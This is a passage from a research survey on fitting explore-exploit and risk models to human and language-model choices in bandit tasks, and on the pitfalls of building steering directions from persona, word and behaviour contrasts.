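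The second term represents directed exploration, because it favors whichever arm is less known. The third term makes choices follow value more closely when the player knows both arms well, and less closely when both are uncertain. Thompson sampling, which draws a random plausible value for each arm and picks the arm with the highest, behaves this way. Binz and Endres (2019) explain in *Where Do Heuristics Come From?* that Thompson sampling depends only on V and TU, whereas a strategy that adds a bonus for uncertainty depends on V and RU.

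*Dissociable neural correlates of uncertainty underlie different exploration strategies* (Tomov, Truong and colleagues, 2020) tested both effects in 31 people. Some arms always paid the same amount, others varied, and players saw labels showing which were which. When only one arm varied, players tended to choose it even if both seemed equally good. When both varied, choices depended somewhat less on the difference in value, though the evidence for this was weak (p = 0.07).

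Changes in w₂ and w₃ are easy to misread. If w₃ is zero, w₁ corresponds to 1/T and w₂ to φ/T, apart from a constant factor. A prompt that doubled the noise T and left the bonus φ unchanged would halve w₂, and a researcher could report a fall in directed exploration that never happened. Using the ratio w₂/w₁ avoids this error. w₃ is a poor measure of how noisy choices are. A higher w₃ makes choices follow value more closely, but it counts as more random exploration because it makes the noise depend more on uncertainty.

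### Expectations that look like a bonus

Players may also try an unfamiliar arm because they expect it to pay well. Suppose a player's initial expectation counts as much as one observed payout. If a prompt raises that expectation by 24 points for both arms, the estimate for an arm seen once rises by 12 points, and the estimate for an arm seen three times rises by 6. The less-known arm gains 6 points on the other, as it would with a bonus of φ = 6. In an equal-information game, both estimates rise by 8 points, so the difference between them doesn't change. In every row of the table, the optimistic player therefore behaves the same as the player with a bonus.

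Zajkowski and colleagues found this trade-off in their own fits, where higher estimates of the change in initial expectations came with lower estimates of the change in the bonus. The difference in the bonus between long and short games did not have this problem, presumably because optimism about the arms has the same effect however many choices are left. They also suggest using more forced choices, so that the payouts outweigh the initial expectation.

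Language models also take expectations from the wording of the problem. Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026), in *Semantic Bandits*, gave three models ten turns on three arms that paid 75, 50 and 25 points, and varied only the arms' names. When the names were random strings, Qwen3-32B tried all three arms in every run. When they were "Highest Reward", "Intermediate Reward" and "Lowest Reward", it tried only the "Highest Reward" arm. This was a good strategy while the names were accurate, but after the researchers swapped the highest and lowest labels, it still tried only 1.7 arms on average, and its losses were 79% of the largest possible.

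Words such as "excellent" and "awful" had a weaker effect. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite usually tried every arm regardless of their names, except when it had to recommend clothes. Gemini could think without limit while the other two models had only 150 tokens, so thinking may explain part of the difference. Each condition had only ten runs.

A label like "Lowest Reward" gives the language model a reason to lower its estimate of an arm's value before trying it, but may not change how much weight it gives to gaining information. Many choice models cannot represent this change in the initial estimate. *Comparing Exploration—Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), for example, uses a model in which every arm starts with the same estimated value.

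In the earlier example, suppose a label lowers the model's estimate of the less-known arm by another 6 points. The true log-odds are then (−16 + 6)/5 = −2. A researcher who calculates ΔQ from the payouts alone still uses −10, and so estimates φ as 0 although the bonus is still 6. Austin and colleagues did not fit a choice model, so it is unknown how much this would distort a real fit.

Expectations may also explain their other main result, that negative payouts led to much more exploration than positive ones. If a model expects an untried arm to pay something above zero, switching looks sensible after a payout of −25 but not after a payout of 25.

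Using meaningless names, or rotating meaningful ones among the arms, stops a label from consistently favoring one arm but doesn't remove the effects of the wider context. With random names, OLMo-3.1-32B tried 2.5 arms on average when the prompt described a bandit problem, but 1.4 when the arms were fields and 1.2 when they were clothes. Adding a warning about misleading names and an instruction to "make sure to explore" raised all three figures to 3.0. As with instructions to be bold, the increase may only reflect obedience. The number of arms tried also doesn't distinguish exploring for information from exploring at random.

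### Why sampling temperature is not the fitted noise

Sampling temperature controls how randomly a language model picks its next token. The log-odds of the answer equal the logit gap between the options divided by this temperature, and at temperature 0 the model always picks the option with the higher logit. The fitted T is broader and measures how loosely the choices follow the quantities in the choice model.

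Wang and Wilson (2026), in *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions*, illustrate the difference with a diner who avoids a favorite restaurant whenever an ex is there. A researcher who doesn't know about the ex will treat these choices as noise. To see how much apparent noise has such a cause, Wang and Wilson gave people the same horizon-task games twice, several minutes apart. Players repeated their choices more often than independent noise would predict. At least 14% of the variability came from consistent responses to what the players had seen.

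For a language model at temperature 0, essentially all of the fitted noise has to come from influences that the fitted formula leaves out. The model might respond to the order of the payouts or to an arm's letter, and the effect appears as randomness if the formula contains only value and uncertainty. *Can large language models explore in-context?* (2024) uses temperature 0 to isolate a model's "deliberate" exploration, but a fit to such choices can still contain plenty of noise. In *CogBench* (Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues, 2024), LLaMA-2-70-chat, an older open-weight model, showed more random exploration than people in the horizon task even at temperature 0.

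Changing the temperature may also leave the fitted noise almost unchanged. Zhang and colleagues tried low, default and high temperatures with the same prompts and found no systematic shift in the fitted parameters. Large gaps between the answers' logits could explain this. If the gap is 8, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 increases the probability of the less likely answer only from 0.03% to 1.8%.

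A researcher comparing two prompts should use the same sampling temperature for both, so that it can't cause a difference in T. As with gambles, a researcher who can read the logits can fit the formula to the gap between them instead of to the sampled answers. The scatter left after the fit shows how much of the model's behavior the formula doesn't capture.

### Thinking before choosing

Letting a model reason before it answers produces some of the clearest changes in fitted exploration. Zhang and colleagues gave several commercial models 300 two-armed games of ten rounds each and compared them with people who had played the same task. The model they fitted to the choices includes a bonus, noise and a tendency to repeat the last choice. They report the inverse of the noise, converted here to T.

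| Model | Change | φ | T |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | Low to high thinking | 1.20 → 2.56 | 2.6 → 2.4 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | Thinking off to high | 0.36 → 1.10 | 6.6 → 2.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Immediate answer to "think out loud" | −0.22 → 2.55 | 3.8 → 3.1 |
| People | – | 1.08 | 2.3 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that thinking increases directed exploration and reduces random exploration. The bonus rose in all three models. The evidence that noise fell is strong for Gemini-2.5-flash, but the change in o3-mini is no larger than the uncertainty in the estimates.

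Less noise may also mean that the model is estimating the arms' values more accurately. The fit assumes that the model estimates each value as an ideal learner would, so any mistakes in those estimates count as noise. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) separated gathering evidence from using it. Players pressed buttons to find the one that was biased towards red, and only the final guess counted. More reasoning reduced the losses from poor use of the evidence by 10.9 percentage points, but reduced the losses from poor choice of buttons by only 3.0.

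The fitted bonus also has problems. Removing the term for repeating choices lowers o3-mini's bonus at high thinking from 2.56 to 1.56. In a harder task with four arms whose payouts drifted, every language model had a negative φ, but this doesn't show that the models avoid uncertainty. When Zhang and colleagues fitted the choices of a standard algorithm that adds an explicit bonus for uncertainty, φ was about −10. Their parameter recovery succeeded in this task, but only with simulated players that followed the formula and had human-like parameters.

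Another of their simulations used an algorithm that ignores uncertainty and picks at random on a fixed share of turns. Raising that share from 10% to 90% moved the fitted φ from −4.5 to 27, because φ is hard to estimate when noise is high. The ratio φ/T moved only from about −0.5 to 0.3. A large change in φ between two prompts is therefore unconvincing if T has also changed a lot.

These results provide little evidence about whether a persona can change exploration parameters, because thinking is a setting that gives the model more computation as well as different text. The instruction to think out loud does change the prompt, but it mainly works by making the model write before choosing.

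### Personas and moods

There is much less evidence on how personas affect exploration than on how they affect risk. In *In-Context Impersonation Reveals Large Language Models' Strengths and Biases*, Salewski, Alaniz and colleagues (2023) asked Vicuna-13B, an early open-weight model, to choose between two arms as if it were a person of a given age. They used six wordings of the prompt and 2,000 ten-round games for each age and wording. As the persona's age rose from 2 to 20, the model put less weight on relative uncertainty (a regression slope of −0.03) and more on value (0.04). Salewski and colleagues note that children also explore more than adults.

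If both weights were positive, a fall in noise alone would have raised both, so the older personas seem to have had a smaller bonus. They also earned more. Part of the effect may arise because the model plays a toddler as someone who is bad at the game.

The other main evidence concerns mood and comes from *Inducing anxiety in large language models increases exploration and bias* (Coda-Forno, Witte and colleagues, April 2023 version). The researchers asked GPT-3.5 to write about 100 words on something that made it feel anxious, something that made it feel happy, or a neutral fact, then put the text before a two-armed bandit task. They ran 200 ten-round games with each of three texts per mood, all at temperature 0. Compared with the anxious texts, the happy ones raised the weight on value by 0.69 and lowered the weights for random exploration by 0.99 and directed exploration by 0.11.

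Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that anxiety makes the model explore more, but the effect on noise is less clear. The happy texts changed the overall response to value by 0.69 − 0.99/TU, which is positive only while total uncertainty (TU) is above about 1.4. In this task, total uncertainty falls to roughly that level once the model has tried each arm once. If the regression used unscaled variables, the happy texts therefore made choices less noisy at the start of a game and noisier later.

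The comparison also leaves out the neutral texts, so the difference could come from happiness, anxiety or both. The reward results don't show which, because the paper calls the difference between anxious and neutral texts not significant but gives a p-value of .003. Three texts per mood is also a small sample, no matter how many games follow each text.

Both studies used free play without forced choices, so the arm that looked better soon had more observations as well. Both also tested models far weaker than today's, and GPT-3.5's activations are not public. Some risk experiments involve learning, such as the foraging game of Okada and colleagues, but the formula fitted to that game has no bonus for uncertainty. If a bold persona had made the model explore distant locations more to gain information, the change could have appeared in the fit as a higher θ, the formula's measure of risk attitude.

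## Choosing what to contrast

Once the fits show that a prompt has changed a parameter, researchers can look for the change inside the network. Most methods compare two sets of activations or relate activations to a measured quantity. The choice of which sets or quantity to use limits what the search can find, however careful the later analysis is.

### What survives the subtraction

Suppose a model sees the same gambles under a bold persona and a cautious one, and researchers record the residual stream at the last token before each answer. As a simplification, treat each activation as a sum:

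x(c, i) = g(i) + w(c) + ρ(c)·d₁ + v(c, i)·d₂ + a(c, i)

Here c is the context and i is the gamble. The term g(i) contains whatever depends only on the gamble, such as its numbers, and w(c) contains the effects of the persona's wording. If the network represents ρ, it does so along some direction d₁. The estimated value of the gamble, v(c, i), lies along another direction, d₂. The term a(c, i) contains response habits, such as a bias towards the letter A or towards gambling in general.

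Subtracting the cautious mean from the bold mean gives the contrast direction:

D = Δw + Δρ·d₁ + Δv̄·d₂ + Δā

Δ means bold minus cautious, and a bar means an average over the gambles. The term g(i) cancels because both sets contain the same gambles. All consistent differences between the contexts remain.

The three gambles in the first section's table each have an expected value of $10. If ρ is 0.5 under the cautious persona and 1 under the bold one, the average worth of a gamble rises from $4.67 to $10, so D = Δw + 0.5·d₁ + 5.33·d₂ + Δā. Researchers observe only D, and many combinations of values for the four terms add up to it. Testing more gambles makes the estimate of D more precise but doesn't separate the terms.

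The mix also depends on the gambles. If every gamble were the 80% chance of $12.50, its worth would rise by only $2. D would then contain as much of d₁ but less than half as much of d₂. Two laboratories that used the same model and personas but different gambles could therefore get different directions.

Good design can remove some of the terms. Swapping the order of the options, as in the behavioral tests, keeps a greater readiness to gamble from showing up as a preference for a letter, but it doesn't remove a constant pull towards gambling (b in the choice formula). The same sum applies to exploration, with the information bonus φ replacing ρ and the arms' estimated rewards replacing the gambles' values.

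*SYNC* (2026) builds persona directions from pairs of responses to the same prompt. Averaging the differences between the paired responses cancels what they share and leaves the persona, along with anything that varies with it. Papers on steering often describe this subtraction more optimistically, and *SYNC* describes the remainder as the persona.

Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, measured how large this remainder can be by planting a confound. For each of ten concepts, they built one training set with a natural mix of topics and another of the same size that drew about 90% of its examples from a single group of topics. They then subtracted the average over all concepts from each concept's mean. With the skewed set, the resulting direction had a cosine similarity of 0.849 to the planted topic (1 means the same direction,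 0 means unrelated). Its steering score fell from 0.565 to 0.306, and deleting the topic component by hand raised it to 0.583.

Their own method scores 0.543, close to this, without using topic labels. It keeps only directions along which the target concept's activations spread more than those of the other concepts. This works when the confound also appears in the other concepts' examples. But the wording of a bold persona appears mainly in the bold prompts, so the filter would probably keep it.

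### Contrasting persona prompts

A common recipe, which *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) applies to 53 traits, has four steps:

1. Write two opposed persona instructions, one for the trait and one against it.
2. Have the model answer the same questions under each instruction.
3. Average the residual stream over the tokens of each response, at each layer.
4. Subtract the mean for responses that lack the trait from the mean for responses that show it.

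All four terms of the sum remain. Averaging over responses also adds the model's own words to the wording term, because a model playing a daredevil writes differently from one playing an accountant, even on questions unrelated to risk.

Kocielnik and colleagues found that risk directions made from personality descriptions mostly changed what models said about themselves, and that the source of the contrast largely determined whether self-descriptions or behavior changed. But persona directions can also change behavior. In *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026), adding an altruism direction made a model share or offer more in three economic games and made its language sound more altruistic. Subtracting the direction had weaker and less regular effects. A change in the amount shared still doesn't show which term of the sum produced it.

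Framings can be contrasted more tightly than personas, because the two prompts can match almost word for word. *Representation Without Control* uses 756 matched pairs in which the same gain or loss is either still open (a "paper" outcome) or settled (a "realized" one). People tend to take more risk after a paper loss than after a realized one. The direction from these pairs, at layer 18 of Gemma 3 4B, also separated the two framings in new prompts written by a different model.

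In the link mentioned earlier, each standard deviation in a prompt's score on this direction corresponded to a difference of 84 Swiss francs in the model's bet. When the researchers controlled for the scenario, the amounts and other features of the prompt, the difference fell to 5 francs and was no longer significant. Within matched pairs, differences in score were almost uncorrelated with differences in bets (a correlation of 0.07). Matching had kept the scenario out of the direction itself, but the prompts still differed in scenario, and the size of the model's bets varied by scenario.

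### Contrasting risk words with safety words

Zhu and colleagues tried a simpler contrast on Gemma-2-9B, with no personas or gambles. They listed 20 words such as "volatility", "peril" and "daring", and 19 such as "stability", "refuge" and "prudence". They recorded the residual stream for each word at many layers and took the average difference between the two lists.

The model makes no decision when it reads a single word, so this contrast is unlikely to capture a risk attitude or an option's value. It does capture the other differences between the lists. The risk list includes "loss", "danger" and "accident", while the safety list includes "gain" and "protection", so the direction also runs from good things to bad ones. Adding this direction to a model might evoke gambling, or it might evoke danger and make the model's choices more cautious.

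The direction barely changed the model's answers to four choices: an 80% chance of $4,000 against a sure $3,000, a 5% chance of $100 against a sure $5, and the same two choices with losses instead of gains. It had more effect on a task closer to its source, in which the model rated the riskiness of 150 activities such as bungee jumping and cheating on an exam. When the researchers steered the model toward risk aversion, the direction from the word contrast changed these ratings more than a vector built from the prices the model would pay for gambles did.

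### Relating activations to an elicited preference

Zhu and colleagues' main method replaces the two lists with a measurement of what the model prefers. Every gamble pays $0, $50 or $100, so three probabilities describe it completely. The researchers collected the preferences as follows:

1. Show the model two gambles in random order, with no record of earlier choices, and ask for one.
2. Keep the gamble it chose and replace the other with a new one, whose probabilities are random.
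3. Repeat for 3,000 choices.

The sequence of winners is a Markov chain, meaning that each step depends only on the one before. The chain spends more time at gambles that the model chooses more often. If there were only two gambles and the model chose X over Y 80% of the time, the chain would spend four times as long at X as at Y. In general, when the probability of choosing z′ over z is π(z′) / (π(z) + π(z′)), the share of time at each gamble becomes proportional to π.

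If the log-odds of choosing z′ are τ times its advantage in utility, as in the choice formula from the earlier sections, then π(z) is proportional to e^(τ·U(z)). The map of preferences therefore depends on choice sensitivity (τ) as well as utility (U). A model with the same utilities but more consistent choices would have a more sharply peaked map.

To link this map to the network, the researchers gave the model a separate prompt for each gamble that described it and asked for one word on how appealing it was, and they recorded the activations. They used Lasso regression, a linear regression with a penalty that sets many coefficients to zero, to predict the preference score from the activations. The coefficients became the steering vector. For comparison, they built another vector in the same way from the largest amount the model said it would pay for each gamble.

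Both vectors moved the four test choices as intended, towards the risky option with a positive multiplier and away from it with a negative one. The vector from the chain had the larger effect on the ratings of risky activities. With that vector, Gemma completed a sentence about stealing a cable connection by calling the act "a slightly more minor offense" than some other thefts.

This is good evidence that behavior is a better guide than vocabulary to what affects a model's choices. It's weaker evidence about why, because the two methods differ in more than their data. The vocabulary method takes a difference of means over single words, while the behavior method fits a regression to descriptions of gambles. A difference of means between liked and disliked gambles would have been a closer comparison.

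The test also has limits. The example prompt for the four choices lists the gamble as option A, and the paper does not mention swapping the order for these choices. The vectors worked best at layer 39, near the end of the network, where an added vector may act as a constant push towards one answer. The researchers chose that layer using the same four choices on which they reported the effect. They repeated the study on Gemma-2-2B, but it already chose the risky option every time, so steering could hardly change its choices.

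A larger problem with calling the result a "risk preference" vector is that the model's ρ, if it has one, is the same for every gamble, because all the activations come from one context with no persona. The quantity that the regression predicts differs from gamble to gamble, and the regression can't assign a coefficient to a constant, because the intercept absorbs it. In the sum above, w(c) and ρ(c)·d₁ are both constant, which leaves only v(c, i)·d₂ and the parts of g(i) and a(c, i) that correlate with preference.

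The vector is therefore closer to a value direction than to a parameter. It should point from unattractive gambles to attractive ones, not from safe ones to risky ones. For anyone who likes money, the best gamble in the set is a 100% chance of $100, which involves no risk. Adding the vector might make the model choose more gambles by making them look more appealing, even if its general attitude to risk had not changed.

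The two vectors built from preferences also suggest that the method doesn't isolate a single risk attitude. The researchers built both from the same activations and changed only how they elicited the preference. The correlation between the vectors' coefficients was −0.63 at layer 1, close to zero at layer 10 and 0.64 at layer 41, so the two measurements agree on a direction only partly, and only late in the network.

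Gilg and colleagues use the same kind of method and call the result a representation of preference, a description that fits the method better. Their task-preference probe, described earlier, reads the token that ends the user's turn. To check whether the probe was simply picking up the task's description, they trained an equivalent probe on a text encoder, a model that represents what a text is about, and it predicted the utilities less well. Zhu and colleagues compared their vector only with the other two. Since a model's preference for a gamble rises with the chance of winning $100, their vector could partly encode that chance.

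Researchers could instead use the regression to predict a parameter. They would fit ρ separately under each of many personas, average each persona's activations, and predict the fitted ρ from those averages. Each persona would then be one data point, so a few dozen personas would have to determine a vector with thousands of entries. The wording term would also return, because personas with a higher ρ will tend to use bolder words.

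### Weighting activations by behavior

A contrast can also weight each activation by the model's behavior. An ordinary difference of means gives every activation a weight of +1 or −1, depending on its set. *Controlling Large Language Model Agents with Entropic Activation Steering* (Rahn, D'Oro and Bellemare, 2024) uses a continuous weight instead. The method is an early attempt to steer exploration, on models that are now old, but its weighting matters for any study of personas.

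Mixtral-8x7B, an open-weight model, chose repeatedly between two buttons whose payouts had a standard deviation of 10 points. Its prompt included an instruction to explore enough to be confident, but the model usually settled on one button after a few presses, even when both buttons paid 100 points on average.

At each step, the researchers generated 25 responses and calculated the entropy of the choices. Entropy is 0 if all the responses pick the same button and about 0.69 if they split evenly. They also recorded the activation at the last token of the prompt. From 65 runs of 50 steps with equal buttons, they calculated:

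u = (1/Z) · Σₖ Σₜ hₖₜ · (zₖₜ − z̄ₖ)

Here zₖₜ is the activation at step t of run k, hₖₜ is the entropy at that step, and z̄ₖ is the average activation over the run. Z is the sum of all the entropies.

Adding u to layer 16 while the model wrote its responses substantially raised the entropy of its choices. Raising the sampling temperature had almost no effect, even at settings where the responses began to break down. A vector with the same entries in shuffled order had no effect. In the steered model's written thoughts, words such as "uncertainty" and "volatility" replaced words such as "reinforces" and "superior". Vectors from the button game also worked when the prompt described slot machines, and vice versa. The method also raised entropy in another open-weight model, DBRX.

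Rahn and colleagues report that subtracting each run's average was essential for a working vector. They suggest that activations become specialized to each run's history, which hides what the runs have in common. Some subtraction is also necessary for the simpler reason that entropy is never negative, so without subtraction u would be a weighted average of all the activations and would mostly contain what every prompt shares.

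Subtracting the average of each run has a further consequence. Write each activation as zₖₜ = mₖ + yₖₜ, where mₖ is the same at every step of run k. The run's average is then mₖ + ȳₖ, and

zₖₜ − z̄ₖ = (mₖ + yₖₜ) − (mₖ + ȳₖ) = yₖₜ − ȳₖ

so mₖ disappears. It contains the system prompt's wording and any disposition that the system prompt sets for the whole run.

Suppose one component of the activation is 13, 12 and 11 over three steps under a cautious prompt, and 23, 22 and 21 under a bold one. After centring, both runs read 1, 0 and −1, and the 10-point difference between the prompts has gone. Higher entropy under the bold prompt doesn't bring it back. The centred activations of each run add up to zero, so raising every weight in the run by the same amount adds nothing to the sum. For the same reason, hₖₜ can be replaced with its deviation from the run's average:

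Σₜ hₖₜ · (zₖₜ − z̄ₖ) = Σₜ (hₖₜ − h̄ₖ) · (zₖₜ − z̄ₖ)

The right-hand side is the within-run covariance between entropy and activation, multiplied by the number of steps. The method therefore finds variables that change with entropy from trial to trial within a run. It could not find a persona's effect on an exploration parameter that stays constant within each run, even if half the runs used a bold persona and half a cautious one.

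Several variables that change from trial to trial could explain the results. Entropy fell quickly as the runs went on, so u also points from late steps to early ones, and towards anything else typical of early steps, such as a short history. Transfer between buttons and slot machines doesn't rule this out, because both games have early and late steps. Subtracting the average for each step as well as for each run would help separate entropy from these other variables.

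Entropy also isn't the same as exploring for information. In the previous section's example, with T = 5, a bonus of φ = 6 raises the chance of trying a less-known arm from 12% to 31% when that arm looks 10 points worse, which increases entropy. When the arms look equally good, the same bonus raises the chance from 50% to 77%, which reduces entropy.

The large effect of u on behavior is compatible with this reading, because adding the same multiple of u at every step turns a quantity that normally varies into a constant. A language model that always computes as if it were at an uncertain early stage would look like one with a different exploration parameter when a choice model is fitted to its behavior. A persona might change behavior in some other way.

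Researchers have to compare activations across runs or contexts to keep dispositions in the contrast. *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2025) does this for betting. Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B played a slot machine on which players lose money on average, under prompts that combined features such as setting one's own goal. Models tend to bet a larger fraction of their money as their balance falls, so the direction from a plain contrast between large and small bets would partly reflect a low balance. The researchers therefore scored each bet against what was usual at the same balance and round, then subtracted the mean activation of the lowest-scoring quarter of rounds from that of the highest-scoring quarter.

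In both models, adding this direction raised the fraction bet by more than adding random directions of the same size did. Removing it lowered the fraction by 0.037 in Gemma and 0.052 in Llama. A direction from a regression that predicted betting from the activations did not change the bets. In Gemma, directions from one gambling game also affected bets in others. Bets moved as predicted in seven of ten combinations, below the researchers' pass mark of eight.

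Because this contrast draws on different prompts, it can capture both the disposition a prompt sets and the prompt's wording. If prompts about setting a goal supplied more of the bold rounds, the direction would partly reflect their wording, and adjusting for balance and round would not remove that. The direction would also reflect temporary reasons for betting more, such as a recent loss.

### Which token and which layer

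The terms present in an activation depend on its token position. An activation from the persona's sentences mostly reflects their wording. One from just before the gamble appears doesn't contain that gamble's value, but it may also contain little of the persona's effect if, as the first section suggested, that effect arises mainly when the model attends back to the persona. An activation at the last token before the answer can contain the parameter, the value and the coming response together.

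Contrasting activations at the answer removes the context completely. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) illustrates this with a choice between $10 now and $100 in a week. The model reads the same question twice, once ending in the letter of the impatient answer and once in the other letter, and the contrast uses the activation at that letter. The question's wording cancels, as would any persona placed before it. Only the difference between the answers remains, including their letters unless the researchers vary the order of the options.

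Kocielnik and colleagues chose the reading position to suit the material. They read task instructions at the point of decision, descriptions of a person over neutral text, and one persona contrast over the model's own responses. Small technical errors in choosing the position also matter. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) reports that fixed positions often held padding or an end marker, and instead sets the position separately for each model.

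The best layer for predicting a quantity is often the wrong one for changing behavior. In Gilg and colleagues' study of Gemma-3-27B, the probe generalized best at layer 32, but steering worked mostly between layers 17 and 26, and best at layer 23. Lee and colleagues predicted betting from layer 22, but adding a direction at that layer alone had no effect. Steering six layers at once worked, using layers 16 to 21 in Gemma and 14 to 19 in Llama. The best layer also depends on the task. Zhu and colleagues' vector from the Markov chain affected choices most at layer 39 and risk ratings most at layer 8.

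With so many layers to try, one may work by luck. Gilg and colleagues reduced this risk by choosing the layer on 50 pairs of tasks and measuring the effect on another 150 pairs that overlapped only slightly with the first sample. Kocielnik and colleagues used the same band of middle layers for all their directions, so no recipe could benefit from a layer chosen to suit it.

### What each recipe can isolate

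| Recipe | What it can find | What it cannot isolate |
|---|---|---|
| Opposed personas or framings, same gambles | Any consistent difference between the contexts, including a parameter | The parameter from wording, average option value or response habits |
| Risk words against safety words | Vocabulary and its associations | Anything that arises only when the model makes a decision |
| Two answers to the same question | What goes with giving one answer instead of the other | Any effect of the context, which cancels |
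| Regression on preferences within one context | The value of an option | A parameter, which is constant; value from features of the option that go with it |
| Regression on fitted parameters across many personas | A state that rises with the parameter | That state from wording or average values that also rise with it |
| Bold bets against cautious bets, across prompts | What goes with betting more than usual | A lasting disposition from passing reasons to bet more, or from the prompts' wording |
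| Entropy weights, centred within each run | Variables that change with entropy during a run | Anything constant within the run, including a disposition set by the system prompt |

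## Testing whether the direction carries the prompt's wording

To separate the effects of a persona's wording from a change in a parameter, researchers need more prompts, chosen so that the wording and the fitted parameter don't always change together. Adding more gambles can't separate them, because both stay the same on every trial under that persona.

### Two personas are two data points

Suppose a researcher runs 1,000 gambles under a bold persona and 1,000 under a cautious one, then scores each activation along some direction. Part of the score is common to all trials under a persona, and the rest varies from gamble to gamble. With k prompts on each side and n gambles per prompt, the sampling variance of the difference between the two average scores is roughly:

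2 · (σ²_prompt / k + σ²_trial / (k·n))

Here σ²_prompt is the variance between prompts that affect choices equally but differ in wording, and σ²_trial is the variance between gambles. Raising n shrinks only the trial term. In this example k is 1, so the prompt term stays at full size. A significance test that treats the 2,000 trials as independent omits the prompt term, so a difference that comes from the choice of words can appear highly significant.

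Almost any direction passes a test of whether two prompts score differently along it. The prompts produce different average activations, and a random direction is almost never exactly perpendicular to the difference. With enough trials, even a tiny gap in scores becomes significant. Comparing the scores with the fitted parameters doesn't help, because two prompts give only two points, and a line through two points always fits perfectly. A random direction also has an even chance of giving the bold persona the higher score.

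Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, used the same difference of means to measure how much a direction for evaluation awareness (whether a model represents that someone is testing it) depends on the prompt's wording. Noël wrote six ways to announce an evaluation and six ways to present ordinary use, then applied all 36 combinations to identical task text. Across ten open-weight models, two directions built with the same wording from different halves of the tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, compared with 0.37 for directions built with different wordings.

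A single task was enough to recover a wording's direction almost exactly (similarity 0.99), so extra tasks added little. This depends on keeping the task text identical. In another group's prompts, where the items varied in form, a single item gave a similarity of only 0.14.

Wording also changed the conclusions. In four Qwen2.5 models, rewriting only the ordinary-use prompts changed the correlation between model size and the awareness score from −0.82 to +0.94. Noël estimates that comparing models on this score requires testing nine or ten wordings under favorable assumptions, while a typical study uses one.

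Averaging the directions from several wordings reduces the effect of any one wording. If every pair of wordings gave directions with a similarity of 0.37, a direction from one wording would have a similarity of 0.61 with the component they all share. Averaging over five wordings would raise this to 0.86, and over ten to 0.92. But the shared component can still reflect wording, because ten bold personas will mostly use bold words, and averaging keeps the effect those words have in common.

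### Crossing wording with the fitted parameter

To separate wording from a parameter, researchers need prompts that share wording but differ in fitted ρ, and prompts that share a fitted ρ but differ in wording. Some candidates are:

| | Higher fitted ρ | Lower fitted ρ |
|---|---|---|
| Bold wording | "You love long shots and bet big." | "Your brother loves long shots and bets big. You are his accountant." |
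| Plain wording | "Judge each option by its best outcome." | "Judge each option by its worst outcome." |

If a direction carries bold wording, the two prompts in each row should get similar scores, whereas if it tracks the fitted parameter, the two prompts in each column should. Prompts have to be assigned to columns by the fitted parameter because their wording can suggest the wrong column, as it did for the "averse" persona in the foraging study. Each cell also needs several paraphrases to measure how much the score varies when the fitted parameter doesn't.

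The test involves varying more than the prompts' vocabulary. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) lists length, syntax, answer format and task framing among the other ways contrasting prompts often differ.

*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) used a crossed design on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A probe trained in the usual way to distinguish benchmark questions from casual user requests did so almost perfectly. When Devbunova rewrote user requests in the format of benchmark questions, the probe classified 94.5% of them as evaluations, but it classified none of the conversational evaluation prompts as evaluations. Rewriting requests in an academic tone had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to layout rather than style.

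Training a new probe on all four combinations of format and purpose cut the error from 94.5% to 7.2%, and the new probe correctly classified every conversational evaluation prompt. However, it may have learned to distinguish the collections the prompts came from instead of anything that evaluations have in common. The test prompts came from the same four collections as the training prompts, and in a space with thousands of dimensions, a linear probe can usually split four well-separated clusters into any two groups.

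Holding out whole contexts guards against this. For a study of personas, the procedure would be:

1. Write many personas with several paraphrases of each, and fit the choice model to each prompt separately.
2. Set aside some of the personas, together with all their paraphrases.
3. Build the direction from the remaining personas.
4. Compare the held-out personas' scores with their fitted parameters, counting each persona as one observation.
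5. Repeat the analysis with the fitted parameters shuffled among the personas, to see how often chance does as well.

Shuffling the labels shows how many held-out personas the test needs. With one on each side, there are only two ways to assign the labels, so perfect separation has a 50% chance of happening by luck. With four on each side, there are 70 ways, and the chance falls to 1.4%. With five on each side, it falls to 0.4%.

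Shuffling also shows how well a meaningless direction can score. Noël took a published set of contrasting pairs, randomly swapped which member of each pair counted as positive, and scored the resulting directions by the original method. These directions reached 70% to 116% of the published scores. The method reports the score from the best layer, so a meaningless direction has many chances to score well. The test prompts were also easy to tell apart without a language model. A classifier that only counted words scored 0.993, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

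### A direction that generalizes but does not steer

Even a direction that succeeds on new wording may represent information that the model doesn't use when it decides.

The paper-versus-realized direction from *Representation Without Control* seems to capture more than one author's phrasing. The realized version scored higher than the paper version in 91% of held-out pairs and in 93% of 28 new pairs written by a different model. It did so less often on prompts that asked for a bet or an investment choice, in 81% of 324 original pairs and 75% of 12 new ones.

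As described earlier, though, its link to the model's bets nearly disappeared once the researchers controlled for features of the prompt. They also steered Gemma 3 4B towards "realized" at four strengths and towards "paper" at one. In every case, the median change was zero for both the bet (1 to 1,000 francs) and the risk rating (1 to 5). The mean bet rose by 7 to 15 francs when they steered towards "realized", but it also rose by 12 francs when they steered towards "paper".

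The researchers think the direction may track whether an outcome is settled without affecting the numerical decision. They limit this conclusion to one model, one layer and steering at the last token. It is also unclear how large an effect there was to find, because their behavioral regressions pool 25 models and don't show how much the framing changed Gemma's own bets. In the pooled data, larger realized losses raised bets, the opposite of the human pattern.

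### Nine ways to build a risk direction

Kocielnik and colleagues made the broadest comparison of what risk directions contain. They built directions with nine methods in Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3-7B and Ministral-3-8B, and measured their effects on two tasks and two questionnaires.

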